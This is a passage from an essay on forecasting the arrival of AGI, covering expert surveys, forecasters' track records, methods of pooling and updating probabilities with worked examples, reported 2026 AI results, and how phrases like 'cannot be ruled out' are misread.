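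Bouchard then looked up the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress, rather than asking for a probability.

The survey can't distinguish between two people who answer 23 percent for different reasons. One might be certain that the picture in 2030 will be mixed, with 23 percent of the panel choosing "rapid" and most choosing something else. This person gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Another might think there is a 23 percent chance that AI advances very fast and everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77 percent chance that nobody does.

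Another problem is that choosing the "best matching" scenario does not mean predicting that it will come true. Someone who expects AI to stall must choose "slow", even though AI in that scenario does much of the work of a research assistant or a software engineer. Similarly, "rapid" could be the best match for a world where AI falls well short of what that scenario describes.

Defenders of the survey answered that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this, and that the question was never meant to measure extreme possibilities. One of them also argued that few respondents had put much weight on "slow", so they can't have found it wildly optimistic. Bouchard replied that if 95 percent had gone to "slow", people could equally have said that the respondents had seen through the framing. Since the wording could be defended either way, the answers can't show that it did no harm.

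The institute accepted the main point. According to an update quoted under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel, the report now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". Mathers, who had taken part in the survey and misread the question himself, largely withdrew the argument, though he still thought Bouchard was far from the typical expert. The 2026 question about AGI is better because panelists give a probability, but it is still the probability that most of the panel will agree.

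### Who was right about 2025 and 2026

These groups disagree, so it helps to compare their track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated its speed. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

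| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026, 97 percent in 2030 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
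| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026 | 100 billion dollars by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two were higher than most experts' but still far too low. He explains that he had expected progress, which sped up in 2024, to fall partly back to its old rate. He had also misjudged how scores rise on tests like these, where going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

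AI solved a major open problem in mathematics sooner than almost everybody expected. In the December 2024 survey of researchers, the median date for solving one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If spread evenly over that period, that chance was only about 7 percent by September 2026, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Todd had given 7 percent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

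The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on AI slowing down soon, but it is weaker evidence about who is right on AGI. All of these results come from the same eighteen months of fast progress, so they are closer to one test than to five. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well in this period without any special insight.

Forecasters who did well on these measures may also not do well at predicting AGI. A forecaster can be right about how fast AI will master problems with known answers and wrong about how much of a job consists of such problems. Most forecasters, including those who underestimated progress on the benchmarks, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The company leaders' most important prediction, as of January 2025, was that AGI would arrive in two to five years, and it is still unresolved. If they are wrong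 about AGI by the same factor as about nearer events, it would take anywhere from two to fifteen years from that date.

A forecaster who admits that their forecast was too slow still has to decide how to correct it. Suppose that in August 2025 someone agreed with Todd's forecast for FrontierMath and had a median of 2050 for AGI. In 2026, the score nearly reached the level they had expected in 2030. Moving their AGI median earlier by the same gap of about four years gives 2046. But the progress also took less than a quarter of the expected time, and shortening the wait for AGI in the same proportion gives about 2031. We can't tell from the benchmark results which correction is right.

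The superforecasters seem to have learned from their record. In the spring of 2026, they expected AI to succeed 80 percent of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Their median for AGI was also slightly earlier than the experts'. So it would be a mistake to automatically adjust a superforecaster's current estimate upwards because superforecasters were too slow in 2025.

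### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that if no group is clearly the most reliable, we should spread probability over most of the dates they suggest. For example, Amodei thought it almost certain that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree see the matter more clearly. But Ord says that when equally well-informed people disagree, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. The people making these predictions also come from different fields, and nobody can judge all of their evidence.

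Ord adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval, for example, spans more than two decades. Murphy and colleagues similarly found that, across the whole LEAP panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

A broad distribution does not imply any particular chance of AGI by 2031. One that stretches over fifty years could put that chance at 5 percent or 30 percent. Ord's argument is still a reason not to be nearly certain that AGI will, or won't, come by 2031. Someone who is sure it will come in 2028 should lower their estimate of the chance by 2031, and someone who is sure of 2080 should raise theirs.

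One reader of Ord's essay gave a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. The reader said that deferring to other experts only made the distribution a bit wider and the median somewhat later. They usually state their estimate from before this adjustment, because otherwise people defer to numbers that already include other people's deference, and a few original opinions end up looking like a broad consensus.

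Bouchard objects more fundamentally that people should change their minds because of reasons, not other people's probabilities. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has said it is impossible for language models to scale to AGI. Bouchard thinks it would be mad for LeCun and everyone else to keep adjusting their estimates until they all gave the same probability. That is a good argument against hiding disagreement, since a field in which everybody reports the average will find its mistakes more slowly. But someone who has to make a decision can't wait until the argument is over. LeCun's claim also covers only language models, so it leaves open how likely AGI is by another method.

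For Ord, the harder question is whose opinion should count. Company leaders know most about unreleased systems, but they need investors, and their job attracts people who believe in AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to spend years estimating its date on Metaculus or with Samotsvety, so those public forecasts probably lean early. AI Impacts designed its surveys to reduce this problem, and in 2023 only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even this sample gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 on the tasks wording. Self-selection can therefore partly explain the early dates on Metaculus, but not every substantial near-term estimate.

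### Combining several estimates

Suppose that three people give AGI by 2031 a chance of 0.1, 2 and 25 percent. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average, which is 9 percent. Another is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 49 and 1 to 3, so the combined odds are 1 to

(999 × 49 × 3)^(1/3) ≈ 52.8,

or a probability of 1.9 percent. With a cutoff of 5 percent, the group rules AGI out by one method and not by the other, although nobody has changed their mind.

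The average of the forecasters' estimates depends mostly on the highest one, while a very low estimate strongly affects the geometric mean.

| Three credences | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2 and 25 percent | 9.0 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 0.001, 2 and 25 percent | 9.0 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 0.1, 2 and 60 percent | 20.7 percent | 3.0 percent |

In the second row, one sceptic's probability is a hundred times lower, and the geometric mean falls by more than three quarters. If that sceptic said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when people find it hard to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

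An advantage of the geometric mean is that the group gets the same answer whether it combines its estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If a result triples everyone's odds, the combined odds triple too, and the probability is 5.4 percent in either order. The average gives 23 percent if the group combines first and 19 percent if it combines afterwards.

The average works better than the geometric mean of the odds when probabilities for separate periods are added up. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and another 1 percent for 2032 to 2036, while a second person gives 25 percent to each period. The geometric mean gives 5.5 percent for each period, which adds up to 11 percent, but it gives 12.5 percent when applied to the whole decade. The average gives 26 percent either way.

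Which method to use depends on why the three people disagree. If they understand AI similarly but have noticed different evidence, the geometric mean is reasonable. If they have incompatible theories and one of the theories is roughly right, the average is better, because it treats each theory as having a one in three chance of being correct. The dispute over whether present methods suffice looks more like the second case. But using the average there means assuming that the three theories are equally credible, which a sceptic denies.

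The choice of people can matter as much as the formula. If two more people join the group and both say 25 percent, the average rises from 9 to 15 percent and the geometric mean from 1.9 to 5.6 percent. If they reached that figure independently, their agreement is some evidence for it. If all three people at 25 percent got it from the same essay, their forecasts rest on a single argument. The public forecasts overlap in this way. Todd, for instance, publishes his own forecasts, appears in FutureSearch's tracker and sits on the LEAP panel.

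Anna doesn't have to give everyone equal weight. If she thinks there is a chance *w* that Ben's view is the right one, her estimate becomes

0.2 × (1 − *w*) + 20 × *w* percent,

which passes 1 percent when *w* is only about 4 percent. If Ben gives Anna's view as much weight as his own, he goes down to about 10 percent. Taking the other person seriously therefore halves Ben's estimate at most, unless he trusts Anna more than himself, while even a little doubt multiplies Anna's by five.

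## Updating on a new argument or result

Anna and Ben might change their estimates because of other people's opinions, but more often the reason is an event, such as a new model or a famous proof, or a published argument they hadn't considered. How much they should change their estimates depends on how much more likely the news was if AGI is near than if it isn't.

### How much evidence each move takes

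That ratio is called the Bayes factor, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose a result had a 30 percent chance of happening if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is then 3. Ben's odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, or 43 percent, while Anna's 1 to 499 become 3 to 499, or 0.6 percent. The same result raises Ben's probability by 23 percentage points and Anna's by less than half a point, so a sceptic whose estimate hardly changes isn't necessarily being stubborn.

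The table gives the Bayes factors for some moves that people make or ask others to make.

| Change in the estimate | Bayes factor needed | Highest chance the evidence can have had if AGI is not near |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | 2.25 | 44 percent |
| 2 to 10 percent | 5.4 | 18 percent |
| 2 to 20 percent | 12 | 8 percent |
| 0.2 to 20 percent | 125 | 0.8 percent |

Going from 2 to 10 percent takes much more evidence than going from 10 to 20, although it is the smaller change in percentage points. The last column follows because the probability of a result if AGI is near can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who goes from 2 to 10 percent because of one result must think it had at most an 18 percent chance of happening in a world without near-term AGI. A result that would probably have happened anyway can't justify the move, however impressive it is.

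### Arguments built on known facts

The formula works for news. It is less clear what to do with an argument whose facts the listener already knew.

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Clark Glymour raised it in 1980 with an example from physics. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory can explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But by the formula, a fact that people are already certain of has probability 1 whether the theory is true or false, so its Bayes factor is 1 and it should not have supported the theory at all.

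One answer is that physicists learned a new fact in 1915, that general relativity implies the known shift in Mercury's orbit. Another is to ask how likely the shift would have seemed to someone who didn't yet know about it, if they accepted the theory and if they rejected it.

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) reviewed the public evidence and "reluctantly" concluded that there is at least a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The essay contains many new facts for a reader who has never looked at this evidence. But a reader who follows the field, and whose estimate already accounts for every benchmark in the essay, can learn only from how the argument connects them. If that reader raises the estimate again because of the familiar benchmarks, that counts the same evidence twice.

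Someone in the second position can ask whether they would have got any step of the argument wrong before seeing it. If not, their estimate should hardly change. Otherwise, they have found a mistake in their old estimate and should correct it, even though nothing in the world has changed. The correction can raise or lower the estimate. For example, Garfinkel's reading of the computing trend gave people who already knew all about recent AI progress a reason to be less impressed by it.

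### Arguments that someone chose because they persuade

People rarely come across arguments at random. Advocates look for the best ones, and readers pass on the ones that struck them.

Suppose that a line of argument has a 30 percent chance of looking convincing if AGI is near and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If one line is picked at random and looks convincing, its Bayes factor is 3. But if an advocate tries ten independent lines and publishes one that looks convincing, the Bayes factor falls to 1.5, because the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, if AGI is near and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, if it isn't. With thirty lines it falls to 1.04, and the argument provides almost no evidence, although the reader sees the same text in all three cases.

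A reader usually can't tell how many of an advocate's attempts failed, but can ask someone equally motivated on the other side for their best argument. Measurements repeated on a schedule are also safer evidence than examples picked afterwards. It also matters why evidence was left out. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated reason for removing evidence was to avoid helping other developers, which would select evidence differently from removing whatever looks unimpressive. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

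The same reasoning applies to opinions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a little weight to the AI company researchers who expect AI to automate their work soon. It argues that if nobody at these companies expected this by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen, so some people expecting it must be some evidence that it will. This is correct, but such predictions can be much weaker evidence than their absence would be. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that some researchers would predict automation by 2029 if it were going to happen, and an 80 percent chance if it were not. Hearing such a prediction then has a Bayes factor of about 1.2, while hearing none would divide the odds by 20.

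### Carlsmith on worry that people can see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried each time an impressive new model comes out, even though they expected AI to improve. He is writing about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the rule he uses applies to any probability, including the chance that AGI arrives. The rule is that a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is.

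In his example, you think there is an 80 percent chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and otherwise at 10. Your estimate today should then be

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent.

Someone who says 10 percent today because the danger doesn't feel real yet, but who would say 50 percent when faced with the model, is inconsistent, because they already know enough to be more worried.

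Carlsmith made this mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Together, these implied a risk of only about 8 percent if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8 percent risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

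People can follow the rule and still predict which way their estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper with the result, should be 99 percent sure that their confidence will rise. The likely small rise balances an unlikely but very large fall. In the same way, Ben's estimate will probably end at zero, because he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2031. Many people take the rule to mean that nobody should be able to make such predictions, and FutureSearch's remark about good forecasters, which comes close to saying this, is too strong.

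The rule does limit how far an estimate is likely to rise. The chance that a credence ever grows *x*-fold is at most 1 in *x*. Anna's estimate is 0.2 percent, so she can think there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that it ever reaches 2 percent, and at most a 1 in 100 chance that it ever reaches Ben's 20 percent. She can also check her estimate against a specific case. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will do 90 percent of a large sample of freelance projects well, and that if it did, she would put AGI by 2031 at 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, which is more than double her whole estimate, so at least one of her numbers is wrong.

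Carlsmith applies the same test to people who won't take a danger seriously until it has academic credentials. If a paper in *Nature* would raise their probability of the danger to 1 percent, and they think there is a 10 percent chance of such a paper, they can't consistently put the probability below 0.1 percent today.

He discusses a harder case, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign one mile ahead. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8 percent. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10 percent. You can therefore expect to become more worried about dying, but only by 2 points, and you will still think it won't happen. If you were at 50 percent after seeing no sign, you would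 have to explain what else you had learned.

The rule assumes that the later self judges better. Someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Someone who expects to be swept along by a product launch should likewise discount that reaction. Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule pedantically. A person asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, such a jump should almost never happen, but the jump shows only that people can't sense the difference between such numbers. And if an old estimate was too low, he thinks it better to say "oops" than to move slowly to look consistent.

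### Eight quiet years

The most regular evidence about AGI is that it hasn't arrived. Suppose that at the end of 2018 somebody gave AGI a 10 percent chance by the end of 2028, spread evenly at 1 percentage point a year. Eight years have passed without AGI, at least by the stricter definitions. Of the original 10 points, only the 2 for 2027 and 2028 are left. The person must also drop the 8 points that didn't happen from the total, so the chance for the last two years is

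2 ÷ (100 − 8) = 2.2 percent.

The Bayes factor gives the same answer. If AGI arrives within the ten years, the chance that the first eight pass without it is 0.2, compared with 1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 0.2 takes them from 1:9 to 1:45. Someone who started at 2 percent would now be at about 0.4 percent.

This fall has little bearing on the next ten years. The chance per year has risen only from 1 percent to about 1.1, because the same one percentage point a year is now a slightly larger share of the remaining probability. A person who gave AGI 10 percent within ten years in 2018 and gives it 10 percent within ten years today isn't dishonestly shifting the deadline, since most of the years in the new forecast weren't in the old one. But they can't still give it 10 percent by 2028 without new evidence with a Bayes factor of 5, enough to raise 2.2 percent back to 10.

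The result also depends on the assumption that the 10 points are spread evenly. In 2018 it made more sense to expect AGI late in the period than early, because no system was close. If half of the 10 points were assigned to 2027 and 2028, eight years without AGI would eliminate only 5 points, leaving a probability of 5 ÷ 95 = 5.3 percent. Years without AGI lower the estimate most for people who expected it early in the period.

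### The results of 2026

AGI didn't arrive in those years, but other relevant things happened. To weigh the results from 2026, we can estimate, using only what was known in late 2025, how likely each result was if Ben's event happens by the end of 2031 and how likely it was if the event doesn't. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the ones below are guesses, but they show which assumptions matter.

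We can divide the worlds without near-term AGI into those where AI progress stalls soon and those where it is lopsided, with AI becoming superhuman wherever a computer can check the answer but remaining poor at work that takes judgement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a reason for this lopsidedness besides the way companies train AI. When a task is easy to check, the AI can test its own work and try again until it passes, so one bad decision does little harm.

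Suppose OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a 15 percent chance of happening if AGI is near or progress is lopsided, and a 1 percent chance if progress stalls. If a stall accounts for 70 percent of the chance that AGI isn't near, and lopsided progress for the other 30 percent, the proof had a 5.2 percent chance in the worlds without near-term AGI (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 15). The Bayes factor is 15 ÷ 5.2, or about 2.9. These numbers imply that someone who had put near-term AGI at 20 percent would have given the proof about a 7 percent chance overall, similar to what careful forecasters had said.

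In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a greater achievement than the Navier–Stokes proof, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI because it came second. After the Navier–Stokes proof, a stall makes up only about 13 percent of the remaining probability that AGI isn't near. If another such proof had a 50 percent chance under either near-term AGI or lopsided progress, and a 10 percent chance under a stall, its Bayes factor would be only about 1.1. It would therefore be a serious mistake to count the first proof's Bayes factor of 2.9 twice and multiply 2.9 by 2.9.

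Together, the proofs nearly eliminate the stall but barely help distinguish near-term AGI from lopsided progress. Some people should give them more weight. Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Anyone who believed, as Benson-Tilsen did, that new insights were what AI lacked should have considered the proofs unlikely even in a lopsided world, so for them the proofs are stronger evidence for AGI.

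The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to the dispute. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent.

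Such a rise is less likely if progress is lopsided, because a computer can't simply check whether a client would be satisfied. If a score above 40 percent by late 2026 had a 30 percent chance with AGI near and a 15 percent chance otherwise, the Bayes factor would be 2, nearly twice that of the Riemann proof. The factor could be lower, because scores on tests like this tend to climb fastest in the middle of the range, and Anthropic chose to publish this score when it launched a product. A freelance project also comes with a finished brief and ends when the client has the work, while someone in a permanent job has to find out what needs doing and deal with the results.

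The doubling of OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours is harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. People who work with agents every day would learn what to hand over whether or not AGI was near, so a Bayes factor of about 1.25 seems generous enough.

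The same OpenAI report also covers where research ideas came from, which may be better evidence about AGI. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in two other areas still credited people with every idea they named. If those answers change over the next year, that will be stronger evidence than another rise in the success rate, because sceptics expect a shortage of new ideas.

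Naam reads the success rates as evidence against fast timelines, and they do count against forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do projects that take a person years. Whether a result counts for or against AGI soon depends on what "soon" means. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 15 percent from 2029 to 2036, and 80 percent later or never. If OpenAI's figures were 20 percent likely given AGI by 2028, 50 percent likely given AGI from 2029 to 2036, and 25 percent likely given AGI later or never, the new probabilities are 3.5, 26 and 70 percent. The same figures therefore lower the chance of AGI by 2028 and raise the chance by 2036 from 20 to 30 percent.

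Multiplying the four factors (2.9, 1.1, 2 and 1.25) gives about 8. A sceptic who already favoured lopsided progress over a stall by, say, 70 percent to 30 gets a factor of only about 1.4 from the two proofs. If this person also gives the Remote Labor Index a factor of 1.4 and OpenAI's figures no weight, the combined factor is about 2.

| Estimate in late 2025 for AGI by the end of 2031 | After a factor of 2 | After a factor of 8 |
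|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 3.9 percent | 14 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 47 percent |

One quiet year out of six lowers the odds slightly, to about five sixths of what they were. Anna and Ben can't apply the table to their current estimates, because those date from the end of 2026 and should already include all of this, but they can work backwards. If the right factor is 8, Ben's 20 percent corresponds to about 3 percent a year earlier, and Anna's 0.2 percent to about 1 in 4,000. If Anna was already at 0.2 percent in late 2025 and hasn't moved, she is treating the year's results as almost no evidence. To defend that, she has to say she expected them.

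### Forecasters who changed their minds

Greenblatt has published both upward and downward revisions to his forecast for the full automation of AI research and development. At the start of 2025, he gave it about a 25 percent chance of happening by the start of 2029 and 50 percent by the start of 2033. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these to about 15 and 45 percent.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 135 days for METR's measure of AI progress in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. Greenblatt lowered his probability for 2029 despite this speedup, because he had thought progress might be faster still. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he had considered it plausible that AI would already manage eight-hour tasks half the time. When that didn't happen, he thought very fast progress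 was less likely, and much of his probability for 2029 had depended on it. His probability for 2033 hardly changed, because steady progress also made it less likely that AI would stall.

The first change roughly halves the odds (a Bayes factor of about 0.5). One reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. If so, an unimpressive GPT-5 would be likely even if AGI were near, and the factor would be closer to 1.

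In April 2026 he raised the 15 percent to just under 30, a Bayes factor of about 2.4, which more than cancelled the earlier cut. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI do software projects that would take a person months or years when the results were easy to check. He had expected AI to handle such tasks at about four times the length of other tasks if they needed few new ideas, but the figure seemed to be about twenty times. He also reported that the models still had poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than their other abilities. He called his new guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that further thought could easily change them.

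The AI Futures Project also reversed direction after moving to later dates at the end of 2025. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, drawing on a report in *The Guardian*, says that Kokotajlo had moved to later dates because he thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told *The Guardian* that many other people had moved to later dates that year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

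About three months later the group moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates. The milestone it follows most closely is the automated coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Only some of the reasons the AI Futures Project lists were new information. New models had kept to the faster trend, and METR had published revised measurements. But the group had also reanalysed existing data, and Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The reanalysis is a case of old evidence. The last change is to the threshold itself, and it is the one most exposed to the gut reactions that Carlsmith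 describes.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the actual chance of reaching the milestone by each date is lower. The group had not previously made this assumption clear.

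Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he got similar dates from extrapolating time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The agreement is some evidence, but he supplied the inputs to all three extrapolations himself, and the authors admit they may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland instead added time to allow for mistakes the model might contain. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. He moved that date to 2030, which now looks better to him than the original date (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives each author's reasoning).

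These reversals are compatible with good forecasting. When Greenblatt's estimate was 15 percent, he could, without contradicting himself, have thought there was up to a 50 percent chance that it would one day double to 30 percent. Repeated moves in the same direction, always for reasons the forecaster had foreseen, would be more suspicious.

Mowshowitz makes this accusation about METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Many people expected AGI sooner after reading the report, but he changed his view only a little. He thinks anyone who made a major update had made a mistake earlier, because people inside the companies had been saying publicly for some time that AI was speeding up their work. His criticism is fair to readers who had expected a doubling and were shocked to see it confirmed, but not to those who had good reasons to doubt it. Greenblatt, for example,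 had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone who had given a doubling a 10 percent chance was right to update a lot. The only way to tell the two groups apart is to check what they wrote beforehand.

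## Stating the estimate and checking it later

A forecast written beforehand is a useful check only if readers can tell what it meant. Experiments on doctors and the public show that "cannot be ruled out" is very unclear.

### What listeners hear

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, often write that they "cannot rule out" a cancer. In *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024) asked 36 doctors at a cancer centre in Jordan how certain such a diagnosis sounded on a scale from 1 to 10. The seven pathologists' answers averaged 5.2. The other 29 doctors' answers averaged 4.5 but ranged from 1 to 10. In a 2014 survey by Lindley and colleagues, summarised on the wiki Libre Pathology, senior clinicians rated the phrase 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

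A 5 on such a scale isn't exactly a 50 percent chance, and a pathologist says "can't rule out" only after seeing something abnormal. But an official who hears the phrase from an AI researcher may assume that the researcher has also seen something. If Anna says "we can't rule it out" and means 0.2 percent, the official could think the chance is close to even.

"Can" and "possible" cause similar misunderstandings. In *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people saw how long a laptop's batteries lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and completed sentences about them. They wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, which was a rare result. Yet people who read that something "can" happen took it to be probable. In a climate experiment described in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023),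 participants chose 45 centimetres as a "possible" rise in sea level, although the distribution they saw gave it only a 10 percent chance. The same participants later put the chance of that rise at 50 percent.

A forecaster who says that AGI is "possible by 2029" may be picking an early, improbable date from a range that covers decades, and the listener hears only that date. The word "possible" partly explains this choice. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon found that people used "possible" for extreme outcomes but did not use numerical probabilities this way. When 114 people in Britain could choose their own words, only 15 percent of their statements named an extreme outcome, but they still overestimated the chance of the outcomes they named.

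The wording of an estimate also affects what people think should be done. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a migraine patient considering a controversial treatment. Nearly all the people who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a chance of 30 to 35 percent. "Cannot be ruled out" draws attention to the event happening, while "very unlikely" draws attention to its not happening. Ben could honestly use either phrase for his 20 percent, but his audience would get opposite ideas of what to do.

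Doctors sometimes tactfully say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often realise this. An audience that suspects an AI researcher of the same tact will take "can't rule out" to mean a higher probability than it otherwise would, even if the researcher wasn't being tactful.

### The official scales

In 2018, Sutskever used the phrase "a serious possibility" about AGI. An American intelligence estimate from March 1951 had used the same phrase about an attack on Yugoslavia that year, and *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, describes how differently people understood it. When a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for, Kent, who had helped write the estimate, said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording,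 and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Kent responded with a five-step scale that pairs each phrase with a range of probabilities. US agencies now use the seven-step scale in ICD 203, a directive the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale. The table shows each scale's phrase for some typical estimates of the probability of near-term AGI.

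| Estimate | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | below the lowest step | below the lowest step | exceptionally unlikely |
| 2 percent | almost certainly not | almost no chance | very unlikely |
| 10 percent | almost certainly not | very unlikely | very unlikely |
| 20 percent | probably not | between very unlikely and unlikely | unlikely |

"Cannot be ruled out" does not appear on any of these scales, but the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, reprinted in Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), defines it as describing an unlikely or remote event "whose consequences are such that it warrants mentioning". This definition sets an upper limit of about 50 percent and no lower limit, and it includes the action reading because it requires serious consequences. In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iran had not obtained enough nuclear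 material for a weapon, but said they could not rule out a purchase from abroad. By this definition, Anna and Ben can both say that AGI by 2031 cannot be ruled out. Teigen, citing earlier work by Barnes, lists the phrase among those too indeterminate to be useful.

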